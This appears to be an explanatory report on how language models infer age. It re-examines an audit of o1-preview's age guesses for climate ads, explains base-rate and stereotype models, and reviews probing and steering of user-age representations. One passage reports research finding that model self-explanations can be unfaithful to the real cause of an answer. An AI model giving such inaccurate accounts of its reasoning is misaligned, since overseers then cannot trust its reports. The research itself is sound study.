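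Fisher's exact test needs no approximation, because it counts the possible results directly. It takes the 31 ads and the 7 errors as given, and supposes that the errors had nothing to do with age. The six senior ads are then like six ads drawn at random from the 31, and there are 736,281 ways to draw them. These are the draws with at least as many errors as the model made on senior ads:

- Four errors: 35 × 276 = 9,660 ways.
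- Five errors: 21 × 24 = 504 ways.
- Six errors: 7 × 1 = 7 ways.

They add up to 10,171, and 10,171 / 736,281 is 0.014. A two-sided test would also count results at the other extreme that are at least as unlikely as the observed one, but there are none, since even a draw with no errors would occur 18% of the time. The p-value is therefore 0.014 for either test, which is more than three times the published one but still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

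A small change in the data would push the p-value above that threshold. If the model had recognised one more ad aimed at seniors, Fisher's test would give 0.07. The test also assumes that the ads are independent, but a single campaign may have supplied many of the ads for young adults. If ten of those were copies of one ad that the model classified correctly, the real comparison would be 13 of 16 against 2 of 6, with a p-value of about 0.054.

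The paper's most useful figure is probably its 95% interval for the difference in recall, which runs from 14 to 80 percentage points. Combining the two groups' Wilson intervals gives the same result, and that method suits small samples much better than the z-test does. The interval suggests that the gap is real but leaves its size very uncertain.

### The authors' robustness checks

Islam and Goldwasser recalculated the gap between age groups after splitting the ads by how much the advertiser had spent, and again after splitting them into five topic clusters. The gap persisted at both spending levels and in four of the five clusters, with values from about 0.47 to 1.0. The remaining cluster contained only one age group, so it could not show a gap. Islam and Goldwasser conclude that neither spending nor topic accounts for the bias.

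The six senior ads are spread over five clusters, an average of just over one per cluster. In a cluster with one senior ad, recall for seniors can only be 0 or 1, so a large gap means very little.

The paper does not give a formula for the gap, so it is also unclear what the gap measures. For gender, the reported gaps of 0.82 for low-budget ads and 0.76 for high-budget ads are close to the difference between how often the model answered "female" for women's ads (95%) and for men's ads (15%). A perfect model would have a gap of 1 on that measure, so a large gap would indicate accuracy. If the age gaps are calculated the same way, they do not show bias.

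Even with a better measure, this check could not establish what role the topic played. All the ads are about climate or energy, so the check only compares subjects within that area. If the gap persists within clusters, differences between those subjects don't fully explain it. The check can't show whether the model would have recognised that an ad about pensions was aimed at seniors. The paper's conclusion that topic doesn't account for the bias also fits poorly with its own error analysis, which attributes the errors to the association between climate and youth.

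To show that the sample was large enough, Islam and Goldwasser calculated the model's scores on samples of 20 ads, then 40, and so on up to the full set. The macro F1 score for age levelled off at about 0.70 by 80 ads, and the gap between age groups settled at about 0.57, with an error below 0.02. They take this as evidence that the findings on age are "not driven by sample variance".

Learning curves normally show whether a model that learns from the data would benefit from more examples. o1-preview did not learn from these ads, and its answers were fixed before the sampling began. The curve therefore shows only how quickly samples of the 121 answers come to resemble the full set, which they must eventually do because larger samples include more of the same ads.

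The audit's gap of 0.57 matches the difference between the recall for the early working group (0.90) and for seniors (0.33). Any sample that includes all six senior ads will give a recall of 0.33 for seniors, so testing whether that figure holds for other ads requires new senior ads. Similarly, if someone flips a coin six times and gets two heads, larger and larger samples of those six flips will settle on 33% heads, and the sample containing all six will have no error, even though the coin may be fair. At the small end of the curve, about a third of random samples of 20 ads would contain no senior ads.

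### Whether the explanations reveal the cause

The model's explanations are the audit's main evidence that a stereotype caused the errors, but a model can give a reason that had no effect on its answer. The prompt's format put the age group first and the explanation second. Once the model has written "18–24" for a climate ad, the obvious 20-word justification is that young people care about the climate, whatever led to the answer. o1-preview reasons internally before it responds, so the explanation may summarise that reasoning, but the audit provides no way to check this.

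*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how to test whether a model's explanation is faithful. Researchers insert a factor into the prompt and record whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the factor. A faithful explanation mentions the factor if and only if it changed the answer. The explanation for the Schrader ad mentioned climate action, but the audit did not test whether the answer would change without it.

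Research on other tasks raises two concerns. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) found that when models decided whether two records described the same thing, their explanations were only weakly faithful, and sometimes less so when the answer was wrong. This matters here because all four senior explanations accompany wrong answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) found that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers worse, so the request for a reason may have affected the audit's results.

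*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results. One set of models predicted how other models would behave, with and without those models' explanations. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. What o1-preview wrote about young people and the climate is therefore a good reason to suspect a stereotype, and it suggests what an experiment should vary.

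### What survives

The model's recall was lower for seniors than for younger groups, and the difference is hard to attribute to chance. The model correctly classified 102 of the 115 ads that younger groups had seen, but 2 of the 6 that seniors had seen (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.003).

The model's tendency to answer "young" for senior ads is also fairly well supported. It gave that answer for 3 of the 6 senior ads, but for only 4 of the 90 ads that people aged 25 to 64 had seen. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.004, which somewhat overstates the evidence because the comparison was chosen after seeing the errors. Both results concern who saw the ads, and they would need to be repeated on many more ads to show how often a model makes this mistake or whether the subject of climate causes it.

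## How a topic turns into an age guess, and why atypical members are missed

A model that answers "young" for a climate ad aimed at older people may have an inaccurate estimate of which age groups care about the climate. But a model with an accurate estimate could give the same answer, because the prompt makes it name one group. The error looks the same in a confusion matrix in both cases.

### What exact probabilities lead to

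Bayes' rule gives the probability of each age group once we know a text's topic:

P(age | topic) = P(topic | age) × P(age) / P(topic)

P(age) is the base rate, here each age group's share of all readers. P(topic | age) is the proportion of that group who read about the topic. P(topic) is the proportion of all readers who do. Dividing by it makes the age groups' probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that 1,000 people read political ads, and that 100 of them read ads calling for climate activism. The numbers are invented.

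| Age group | All readers | Proportion who read activism ads | Readers of activism ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young (18–24) | 100 | 35% | 35 |
| Early working (25–44) | 250 | 10% | 25 |
| Late working (45–64) | 250 | 8% | 20 |
| Senior (65+) | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |

Readers of the activism ads are therefore 35% young, 25% early working, 20% late working and 20% senior. Young people are the smallest group of readers overall, but they are seven times as likely as seniors to read about activism, so they are the largest group among the ads' readers.

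Suppose a topic has 100 readers and the young are the largest age group, with 35. A model that has learned these proportions and is given only the topic should put the chance that any reader is young at 35%. If it has to name one group, "young" is the guess most likely to be right. The evidence is the same for every reader, so the model should guess "young" all 100 times, getting 35 right and 65 wrong. Its recall is then 100% for the young and zero for every other group, even though its probabilities are accurate.

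To guess the 20 seniors' age correctly, the model would need other evidence in the text, such as a mention of Medicare. Teaching it more about age and activism would not help, because its probabilities are already exact.

If the model instead named groups at random in proportion to their probabilities, it would answer "senior" a fifth of the time. Recall for seniors would rise from zero to 20%, but overall accuracy would fall from 35% to 26.5% (0.35² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.20²). Judging models by overall accuracy therefore favors those that never name the smaller groups.

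Adding up the answers makes the distortion worse. An auditor who ran this model on all 100 readers and counted the results would conclude that activism ads reach only people under 25, when 65% of the readers are older. If the model output its probabilities instead, the auditor could average them and get the right age mix.

Base rates affect the answer as much as the topic does. If only 50 of the 1,000 readers were young and 450 were seniors, and each group kept the same reading habits, we would expect the activism ads to have 17.5 young readers, 25 of early working age, 20 of late working age and 22.5 seniors. The best single answer would then be "early working".

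### When the association itself is exaggerated

The other possible error is believing that the readers are younger than they are. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a well-known explanation for such beliefs in the 1970s. They argued that people often judge probability by representativeness, meaning how typical something seems of a group. By their definition, a trait is representative of a group if it is much more common there than in a comparison group, even if it is rare in both.

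Economists later turned this idea into a formula. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, measure how representative a type is of a group with a ratio:

R = P(type | group) / P(type | comparison group)

In their leading example, people think of Florida's residents as elderly, but only about 17% are over 65. The largest age bracket is 19 to 44, as in the country as a whole. The over-65s come to mind first because their share of Florida's population is the highest relative to their share in the rest of the United States. When asked how old Floridians are, people in effect answer the easier question of which age group sets Florida apart.

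"Climate activists are young" has the same form as the claim about Floridians. Young people may be overrepresented among climate activists without making up most of them.

The model that Bordalo and colleagues propose assumes that people know the true shares but recall a distorted version of them, which gives extra weight to representative types. One version of the formula is:

believed share = true share × R^θ / (sum of the same product over all types)

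The parameter θ sets how strongly the belief is distorted. At θ = 0 the belief is accurate, and as θ rises the most representative type gets more weight.

A second invented topic, clean energy, shows how this affects an age guess. Its readers are only slightly younger than average. The comparison group is everyone who reads political ads, and θ is 1.

| Age group | True share of clean-energy readers | Share of all readers | R | Believed share |
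|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 20% | 10% | 2.0 | 34.3% |
| Early working | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 30.9% |
| Late working | 25% | 25% | 1.0 | 21.4% |
| Senior | 25% | 40% | 0.625 | 13.4% |

For clean energy, a model with exact probabilities would answer "early working", but one with the distorted belief would answer "young", the smallest of the four groups. When θ is 1 and the comparison group is all readers, the formula effectively counts the topic as evidence twice. The true share already reflects how much the topic favours the young, and the ratio applies the same adjustment again.

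For the activism ads in the earlier example, the same distortion would raise the estimated share of young readers from 35% to 71% and cut the estimated share of seniors from 20% to 6%. The forced choice would still be "young", which was already the best answer. A forced choice therefore reveals an exaggerated association only when the exaggeration is large enough to change which group ranks first.

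The distortion differs from getting a conditional probability backwards. Bordalo and colleagues make this point with the belief that the Irish have red hair. About 10% of them do, but people guess a higher share. If people were confusing this share with the share of redheads who are Irish, they would guess too low, because the Irish are a tiny part of the world's population. People also overestimate the average age of Floridians, which confusing two probabilities wouldn't obviously explain.

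A more extreme version of the formula, in which people recall only the few most representative types and give the rest no weight, fits the audit's lack of "senior" answers. Someone who thought about climate activists this way would overlook seniors rather than judge them unlikely.

The theory also predicts that a group's stereotype depends on which other group it is compared with. In a laboratory test, Bordalo and colleagues showed people a group of everyday objects next to a second group. When they changed only the second group, people's beliefs about the first shifted towards whatever now set it apart. For real groups, they report that earlier research found many stereotypes about race and gender to be roughly accurate, and that the evidence for exaggeration is stronger for age and politics.

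### Evidence of exaggeration in language models

Bordalo and colleagues described human memory, and a language model might not use the same shortcuts. It could still reproduce the same beliefs, because it learns from text that people wrote. If writers mention young climate activists out of proportion to their numbers, a model can learn that exaggeration without adding any of its own.

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of exaggeration with political parties in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*. They used ten questions from a long-running American election survey, on subjects such as health insurance and defence spending. Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves on a scale for each question, usually from 1 to 7. The researchers asked six language models where each party stood and compared the answers with the supporters'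 own placements. Human respondents had also said where each party stood.

Their main measure, γ, comes from the 2016 theory:

believed average = (1 + γ) × group's true average − γ × other group's true average

A γ of zero means the belief is accurate, and a γ of 0.5 means it overshoots by half of the real gap between the groups. Suppose Republicans average 4.5 on some question and Democrats 3.5. The human respondents' average γ of 0.44 would put the believed Republican average at 4.94. GPT-4's γ of 0.89 would put it at 5.39, and Google's Gemini Pro, with a γ of 1.66, would put it at 6.16. All six models exaggerated more than the human respondents, and Llama 3 8B was the closest to them at 0.59.

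The results behind these averages varied a lot between questions. They were also weaker on a second set of questions, about moral values such as loyalty and fairness. On that set, γ ranged from 0.02 to 0.90 for five of the models. It was negative for Llama 3 8B, which means that model didn't exaggerate the difference in the expected way.

Part of the measured exaggeration may come from the wording. The models had to place "the Republican Party", and a party's leaders and platform can be more extreme than its voters. A model that placed the platform correctly would then appear to exaggerate the voters' views. The wording explains less of the gap between models and people, because people answered the same question and overshot by less.

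The study was about party, not age, and its six models date from 2023 and 2024. It makes it more plausible that models exaggerate the link between climate and youth, but we would also need to know how strong the real link is.

### How participation varies with age

Surveys of what Americans do give a rough idea. The age groups differ slightly between surveys, so the table below runs from the youngest group to the oldest. The voting figures come from USAFacts' *How does voter turnout in the US differ by state, age, sex*, which uses census data and the same four age groups as the audit. The donation figures come from *How Americans Are Engaged With News, Politics, Religion and Civic Life* (Shearer, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 5,393 adults for the Pew Research Center. The volunteering figures come from Pew's age breakdown of the same survey.

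The figures on protests and on contacting officials come from two YouGov polls of about 1,100 citizens each, *Protests* (2025) and *Protests* (2026). The climate figures come from Pew Research Center's *Gen Z, Millennials Stand Out for Climate Change Activism, Social Media Engagement*, which dates from 2021, when the audit's ads were running. It compares generations, and its youngest group, Gen Z adults, was then aged 18 to 24, the same as the audit's "young" group.

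| Act | Youngest | Second | Third | Oldest | Link to youth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged with climate content online, 2021 (social media users) | 45% | 40% | 27% | 21% | Holds |
| Took at least one climate action in the past year, 2021 | 32% | 28% | 23% | 21% | Holds, mildly |
| Volunteered in the past year, 2025 | 32% | 31% | 26% | 25% | Holds, mildly |
| Protested in the past year, spring 2026 | 13% | 13% | 8% | 8% | Unclear |
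| Protested in the past year, October 2025 | 15% | 10% | 10% | 14% | Fails |
| Voted in 2024 | 47.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% | 74.7% | Reverses |
| Gave to a political group or campaign in the past year, 2025 | 6% | – | – | 18% | Reverses |
| Has ever called a representative | 8% | 15% | 20% | 34% | Reverses |
| Has ever written to an elected official | 8% | 14% | 26% | 39% | Reverses |

Young adults are more likely than older adults to act on climate change. Pew found that Gen Z adults were about one and a half times as likely as Baby Boomers and older adults to have done at least one of four things: donated to a climate organisation, contacted an official about the climate, volunteered for a climate activity, or attended a climate protest. The gap was wider online, where Gen Z users were more than twice as likely to follow, like or share climate content. Party mattered more than age, since Democrats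 were roughly three times as likely as Republicans to have taken one of the four actions.

But these figures are P(topic | age), and the model has to guess P(age | topic). Gen Z adults were only about 12% of American adults in 2021. Overall, 24% of adults had taken a climate action, so Bayes' rule gives the Gen Z share of them as:

0.32 × 0.12 / 0.24 = 0.16

Baby Boomers and older adults made up about 35% of the adult population and, by the same calculation, about 31% of the people who had acted. So nearly twice as many Americans over 56 had taken climate action as Americans under 25. Millennials, then aged 25 to 40, were the largest group, at about 33%. If the readers of a climate ad resembled the people who take climate action, the best forced-choice answer would be "early working", and "young" would be right about one time in six.

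Polls show no consistent age pattern in protesting, though it is perhaps the activity people most associate with the young. YouGov's October poll found that people over 65 were about as likely as people under 30 to have protested in the past year. In the spring poll, the younger group was ahead by five points, but each age group had only 200 to 300 respondents, so a gap of that size could be chance.

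Crowd surveys suggest that protesters are older, at least at recent demonstrations against President Trump. The sociologist Dana Fisher, whose team surveys people at protests, found a median age of 51 at a rally in Washington in April 2025. Washingtonian reports that it was the oldest crowd she had ever surveyed. The median age at the first "No Kings" protest in June was lower, at 36, according to Fisher, quoted by AlterNet. In October, the typical attendee in Washington was a woman in her 40s, according to Axios' *Your typical No Kings attendee in D.C., according to data* (2025).

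These crowds gathered for causes other than climate, and climate marches may draw younger people. But older climate activists have their own organisations, such as Third Act, which the climate campaigner Bill McKibben founded for Americans aged 60 and over who want to fight climate change and protect democracy (The 19th, 2025).

A crowd of protesters can also be mostly over 30 when young people protest at the same rate as other adults, or even at a higher rate. People under 30 are about a fifth of American adults. If 15% of them protested, compared with 12% of all adults, they would make up only about a quarter of the protesters (0.15 × 0.20 / 0.12).

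Older people are more likely than young people to vote, donate and contact officials, which is the reverse of the association with youth. The turnout figures are self-reported, and the U.S. Census Bureau (2025), in *2024 Presidential Election Voting and Registration Tables Now Available*, lists misreporting among the reasons they can differ from official counts. However, misreporting would have to be very uneven across age groups to produce a 27-point turnout gap.

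The figures on contacting officials need more caution, because YouGov asked whether people had ever done it, and older people have had more years to do it. For example, in the same poll, people over 65 were more likely than people under 30 to have ever attended a march or rally (22% versus 13%), but less likely to have protested in the past year. YouGov also presented calling and writing as forms of protest, so someone who once wrote to a senator about a lost pension cheque might not have counted it.

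Shearer and colleagues sorted Americans by how they take part in public life. The most politically active group, 9% of adults, was about equally common at every age, and 65% of its members had contacted an elected representative in the past year. People outside this group contact officials too, so these figures don't give the rate for each age, but they suggest that the age gap in recent contact is smaller than the gap in lifetime contact. Neither survey gives any evidence that young people contact officials more than older people do.

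This bears on the Schrader ad, whose subject points mildly towards the young but whose request to lobby a congressman points away from them. Bayes' rule can combine the two. Take the invented activism readers again, with their generous 35% for the young, and suppose that the ad also asks people to phone their representative. We can multiply each group's share by YouGov's figure for having ever called one, treating the two age scales as roughly equal:

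- Young: 35 × 8 = 280
- Early working: 25 × 15 = 375
- Late working: 20 × 20 = 400
- Senior: 20 × 34 = 680

These add up to 1,735, so seniors rise from 20% to 39% of the expected audience, the young fall from 35% to 16%, and the best answer becomes "senior". This assumes that, within each age group, people who read about activism are no more likely to phone than anyone else. The lifetime figures probably overstate the effect. If recent calls were equally common at every age, the best answer would still be "young".

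None of these surveys measures who sees an ad. The larger climate collection behind the audit does include viewing records. In those records, most viewers of clean energy ads were aged 25 to 34, which supports "early working", as do the figures on climate action.

### Base rate or stereotype in the audit

The model assigned three of the four misread senior ads to young adults, who had 21% of the audit's ads, and one to late working age. If it had defaulted to the most common group when unsure, it would have assigned all four to early working age, which had 68%.

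If the model had distributed its four wrong answers at random, in proportion to how many ads the other three groups had, there would have been about a 3% chance of at least three landing on "young" and a less than 1% chance of none landing on "early working". These figures somewhat overstate the evidence, because the comparison was chosen after seeing the errors.

The wording of the senior ads is a more likely cause of these errors than base rates. o1-preview never saw the make-up of the sample, so it couldn't have been following the sample's base rates. If it had assumed that online ads in general go to young people, it should have answered "young" too often for everyone, but it gave that answer for only 4 of the 90 ads that people aged 25 to 64 had seen.

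The subject of climate alone can't explain why the model guessed "young", because all 121 ads were about climate or energy and it gave that answer for only 29. Islam and Goldwasser list one ad that warned of irreversible damage by 2030 and urged people to switch to a renewable energy plan now. Only people aged 45 to 64 had seen it, and the model assigned it to early working age because such people "can switch energy plans". The ad is about as urgent as any in the collection, but switching energy plans is something a householder does. If the model relies on a stereotype, it seems to link young people with calls to political action or general ideals, and what an ad urges people to do can override that link.

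Only two of the four senior errors clearly fit even this narrower stereotype. On the Schrader ad and the clean-water ad, the model's stated reasons connect environmental concern with youth. Its reason for the Hebrew University ad was that universities have students, which is a different association. The Pennsylvania Senate ad was about an election, and the model answered 45 to 64. People over 65 vote at a slightly higher rate, but there are about a third more Americans aged 45 to 64, so that group casts more votes. A model with exact probabilities could have given the same answer.

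For those two, the evidence on whether the association was exaggerated is mixed. Judging by the participation figures, it was, since people under 25 made up only about 16% of Americans who had taken climate action. But in the audit's own ads, the model was right in 22 of the 29 cases (76%) in which it answered "young". A forecaster who knew that ads of this kind reached the young three times out of four would have given that answer every time and missed the same seniors. That rate may not hold for ads from a wider range of campaigns.

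Four misread ads aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. More forced choices of the same kind would only partly help, because an accurate association and an exaggerated one often lead to the same answer. Asking the model for a probability for each age group would be more informative. Suppose it gave "young" a 75% probability for each ad in a large set. If about 75% of those ads had reached young adults, the association would be accurate and the errors would come from requiring a single answer. If only 30% had, the association would be exaggerated.

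## What models represent about a user's age, and attempts to steer it

Researchers can also learn what age a model has inferred by examining its internal state instead of its answers. Outsiders can't do this with o1-preview, which OpenAI keeps on its own servers, but they can with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most of this research is about chatbots and their users, so it concerns inferring the age of a text's author rather than that of an ad's audience.

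### Reading an age from a model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for the user's age in the activations of Llama 2 Chat 13B, an early chatbot model from Meta. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum for each age group:

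score for group g = w_g · h

Here h is the list of activations (5,120 numbers in this model), and w_g is a list of weights that the probe learns from labelled examples. The probe predicts the group with the highest score. Because a probe can do so little by itself, high accuracy suggests that the activations already contain the information in an accessible form.

To get labelled examples, Chen and colleagues had language models write 4,000 conversations with users who were children, adolescents, adults or older adults. They added the words "I think the age of this user is" in the chatbot's voice and trained the probe on the activations at that point. The best probe correctly identified the age group in 98% of the conversations from the same set that it had not been trained on.

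However, a model inventing a conversation with a teenager may well make the teenager talk about school and video games. The probe could then reach 98% accuracy by recognising topics. To isolate the effect of topics, researchers need to vary them separately from what users say about their age.

### Stated ages and stereotyped topics

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, did this with 14,000 conversations built from templates. They tested three open-weight models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, which are small by the standards of commercial chatbots, at seven to nine billion parameters. About 5,000 conversations test age, and the rest test gender, race and socio-economic status. The age groups are children (under 11), teenagers (11 to 19), adults (20 to 64) and older adults (over 64).

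In each conversation, the user introduces themselves and then makes six requests for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. A typical request is "I am really into going to the mall. Do you have any recommendations?", where going to the mall is a hobby linked to teenagers. There are four types of conversation:

- **No stated age, neutral topics:** the user says hello and asks about things like bread, water and watching films.
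- **No stated age, stereotyped topics:** the user says hello and asks about things linked to one age group.
- **Stated age, neutral topics:** the user says, for example, "I'm a 16-year-old", and asks about neutral things.
- **Stated age, clashing topics:** a 75-year-old, for example, asks about things linked to teenagers.

Neplenbroek and colleagues took most of the stereotyped items from 141 social science articles. They included items that a group actually prefers as well as items that people only associate with it, so some of these topic cues may be accurate on average. They still argue that a model should stay neutral about a user who hasn't given an age. That standard is stricter than accuracy, because a topic can be real evidence about age.

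### Four measures of the same guess

The researchers trained their probes only on introductions, using 1,282 for age. Besides the four age groups, the age probes had a fifth option, "no information", for introductions like "Hello". The probes reached 100% accuracy on introductions by the middle layers of each model. The researchers then applied the probes after one, three and six requests. The figures below are from the end of the conversation, averaged over each model's last five layers.

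The second measure is surprisal, which is how unexpected a word is to the model:

surprisal of a word = −log(probability the model gives that word)

The researchers again added "I think the age of this user is" and compared the surprisal of words for each age group. If a model gave "teenager" a probability of 5% and "adult" 2%, their surprisals would be 4.3 and 5.6 bits, and "teenager" would count as the model's guess because its surprisal is lower. The measure records only which group comes first, so a narrow lead counts as much as a wide one. It is also a kind of forced choice, because it has no "no information" option.

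The other two measures use the models' answers, since those are all that users see. The researchers asked directly, "What is my age?" They suspected that models might refuse to answer, so they also asked five indirect questions, such as "How much sleep should I get at my age?" and "In which year do you think I was born?" A program searched the answers for ages and keywords, and counted an answer toward an age group only if it named no other group. This misses some cases, since Gemma sometimes advised older users on staying mentally sharp without mentioning their age.

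### When the user doesn't give an age

The table shows how often the probe's reading matched the age group linked to the topics. The figures in brackets show how often the probe gave the same reading after neutral topics.

| Topics linked to | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 99.8% (100%) | 94.8% (90.4%) | 35.5% (0.9%) |
| Teenagers | 41.8% (0%) | 20.3% (0%) | 0.6% (0%) |
| Adults | 10.6% (0%) | 11.7% (0%) | 8.6% (0.2%) |
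| Older adults | 21.2% (0%) | 0.6% (0%) | 2.0% (0%) |

Topics linked to teenagers had a clear effect on Gemma and Llama. Topics linked to older adults had about half as much effect on Gemma and almost none on the other two models. This resembles the climate audit, where o1-preview rarely answered "senior". But none of the topics here are political, so the experiment doesn't show whether talk of climate activism would make a model represent a user as young.

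The effects on race and gender were much stronger. After stereotypically Asian topics, Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. For Llama, the share of users classified as Hispanic rose from zero to 53.8%. The paper's general conclusion that models infer users' traits from stereotypes rests largely on results like these, and the evidence for age is weaker.

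The oddest result is that the probe's classifications for Gemma and Llama shifted towards "child" even without stereotyped content. After six requests about things like bread and water, it classified nearly every user as a child. In the same neutral conversations with Llama, however, "teenager" had the lowest surprisal 94% of the time, and the answers to indirect questions most often named adults. It is hard to say which of these results, if any, reflects the model's real guess.

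The drift may come from the probe. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained it on one-line introductions, and activations after six rounds of conversation could differ in many ways unrelated to age. The probe would still output one of its five options. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of probe transfers badly. They trained probes on messages with explicit cues about the user, then tested them on ordinary conversations, scoring them against the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user. Macro F1 fell from 0.98 or 0.99 on explicit cues to about 0.4 on the conversations. Their tests included gender and education but not age.

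Training probes on real conversations doesn't solve the problem either. In a 2026 study of real chatbot users, Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes to predict users' self-reported traits. The probes generally beat simple baselines in some later layers, but the best macro F1 scores were only around 0.4 when the probes had to choose among all the groups for a trait.

A drift towards "child" also appears in models that take speech as input. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tested whether these models adapt their answers to the speaker's age. Speech moved the answers towards those suited to a child, whatever the speaker's age. Compared with text that gave no demographic information, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points for child speakers and fell by 47 for adults. This test differs from probing, but it shows that a default towards children can affect a model's answers as well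 as a probe's readings.

In the templated conversations, the models' answers revealed very little. At the end of the conversation, none of the three models ever named the stereotyped age group when asked directly for the user's age. Across all four traits, Neplenbroek and colleagues report that models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers to direct questions. Indirect questions revealed slightly more. After topics linked to teenagers, Llama named teenagers in 9.1% of its answers, up from 2.2%. But after topics linked to older adults, it named older adults in only 0.1%, down from 1.5%.

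A model can also adapt to an inferred age without naming it. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared matched conversations with and without demographic cues, each ending in a request for five films. Cues linked to children, such as playground games, changed the recommendations of all five models they tested. The recommendations tended to change more when the cues had shifted the model's activations further. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not be inferring the user's age. A conversation about playgrounds could lead to children's films simply because the subjects are related.

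### When the topics contradict a stated age

This table shows how often the probe still read the age that the user had stated.

| User says they are | Topics | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An older adult | Neutral | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| An older adult | Linked to adults | 100% | 100% | 95.6% |
| An older adult | Linked to teenagers | 89.5% | 100% | 77.2% |
| An older adult | Linked to children | 96.2% | 100% | 76.6% |
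| A teenager | Neutral | 76.2% | 97.8% | 31.8% |
| A teenager | Linked to older adults | 97.2% | 93.8% | 42.2% |
| A teenager | Linked to adults | 95.5% | 94.4% | 32.8% |
| A teenager | Linked to children | 61.4% | 77.5% | 6.7% |

The probes rarely misplaced older adults who stated their age. Even when these adults talked about teenagers' interests, Gemma's probe classified them as teenagers in only 6.5% of conversations, and the probes for Llama and OLMo never did.

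Teenagers were more likely to be misclassified, mainly as children. When they talked about children's interests, OLMo's probe classified them as children 91.4% of the time. It already did so in about 65% of neutral conversations, so the stereotyped topics strengthened an existing tendency. In Gemma, talking about older people's interests made the probe more likely to classify teenagers correctly, perhaps because it offset the tendency to classify them as children.

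The probes usually classified users who said they were children correctly, whatever the topics. For adults, Llama's probe was right at least 95% of the time. Gemma's and OLMo's were much less reliable, but they were about as unreliable after neutral topics (70% and 38%), so stereotypes explain few of their errors. Stereotypes again had a larger effect on how the probes classified race. When users said they were white but talked about stereotypically Asian interests, Gemma's probe classified them as Asian in 68% of conversations.

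The comforting result for older adults depends on them stating their age. If a 70-year-old asks about going to the mall without mentioning their age, the model receives the same text as it would from a teenager. The results for users who gave no age then apply, and in those both Gemma and Llama moved towards "teenager". Similarly, most of the senior ads in the climate audit gave no explicit sign of their viewers' age.

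### Steering towards the stated age

Researchers can also use a probe's weights to change what a model represents, which is called steering. Neplenbroek and colleagues adapted the method from Chen and colleagues. They multiplied the weights for the desired group by a factor N and added the result to the activations in ten of the model's later layers:

new h = h + N × w_g

This raises the probe's score for that group by N times the squared length of w_g even if the model's behaviour doesn't change, so the researchers measured the effect with surprisal and the models' answers instead. They chose N separately for each model (1 for Llama, 2 for OLMo and 200 for Gemma, whose probe weights were much smaller). If N is too large, the text breaks down. When steered towards "male", Gemma once ended up repeating phrases about a "son".

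When users had stated an age that clashed with their topics, steering towards the stated age generally worked. After steering, the stated group had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations across all four traits, according to the main text. For older adults who talked about teenagers' interests, the figure rose from 49% to 97% in OLMo and from 92% to 100% in Llama. The weakest age result was in Gemma for adults who talked about teenagers' interests, where the figure rose from 54% to 72%, slightly below the 77% given in the main text.

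Most of Gemma's other surprisal results for age are uninformative. In its neutral conversations, "child" and "older adult" each had the lowest surprisal 91% of the time, and "teenager" 84%, which is possible only if the groups often tied. After steering, the stated and stereotyped groups both scored 100% in several comparisons, so these scores aren't evidence that one had replaced the other.

The models' answers give clearer evidence. In all three models, steering raised the share of indirect answers that named only older adults for older adults with teenage interests, from 20.5% to 28.2% in Gemma, from 58.5% to 67.0% in Llama, and from 35.4% to 48.8% in OLMo. But Llama named teenagers less often after the researchers steered it towards "teenager".

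### Why removing a guess may be harder than replacing it

For users who hadn't stated an age, Neplenbroek and colleagues steered the models towards "no information" instead. Ideally, this would have stopped the models from naming the age group suggested by the topics. The table shows how often the models' indirect answers named that group before and after steering.

| Topics linked to | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
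|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 0.3% → 1.8% | 3.0% → 9.4% | 5.5% → 13.2% |
| Teenagers | 0.7% → 0.4% | 9.1% → 8.7% | 17.6% → 15.8% |
| Adults | 9.9% → 7.5% | 15.6% → 11.2% | 15.6% → 19.7% |
| Older adults | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 1.0% → 0.5% |

Mentions of the stereotyped group rose in six of the twelve cases and fell in the other six. The largest changes were in the wrong direction, as mentions of children roughly tripled in Llama and more than doubled in OLMo.

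One likely reason is that the probe learned "no information" from greetings like "Hello" and "How are you?", so steering in that direction should make the activations look more like those after a plain greeting. The probe was not trained to cancel the effect of a conversation about playground games. Those topics also remain in the conversation, where the model can still use them.

Someone who asks "What should I be learning at my age?" expects an answer that assumes some age. Steering towards "older adult" makes one such answer more likely, but steering towards "no information" doesn't supply an alternative. A sensible response could be to ask the user's age, but that is a form of abstention, which researchers can encourage more directly through the prompt.

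Perhaps deleting a signal would work better than adding another one. Yan and colleagues tried this by averaging the difference that a type of cue made to the activations, which gave them a direction v. They then reduced the activations along it:

new h = h − α(v · h)v

Setting α to 1 removes that component exactly. Their strongest setting was 5, which reverses the component and makes it four times as large. Steering at that setting may succeed by pushing a model towards the opposite association rather than making it neutral.

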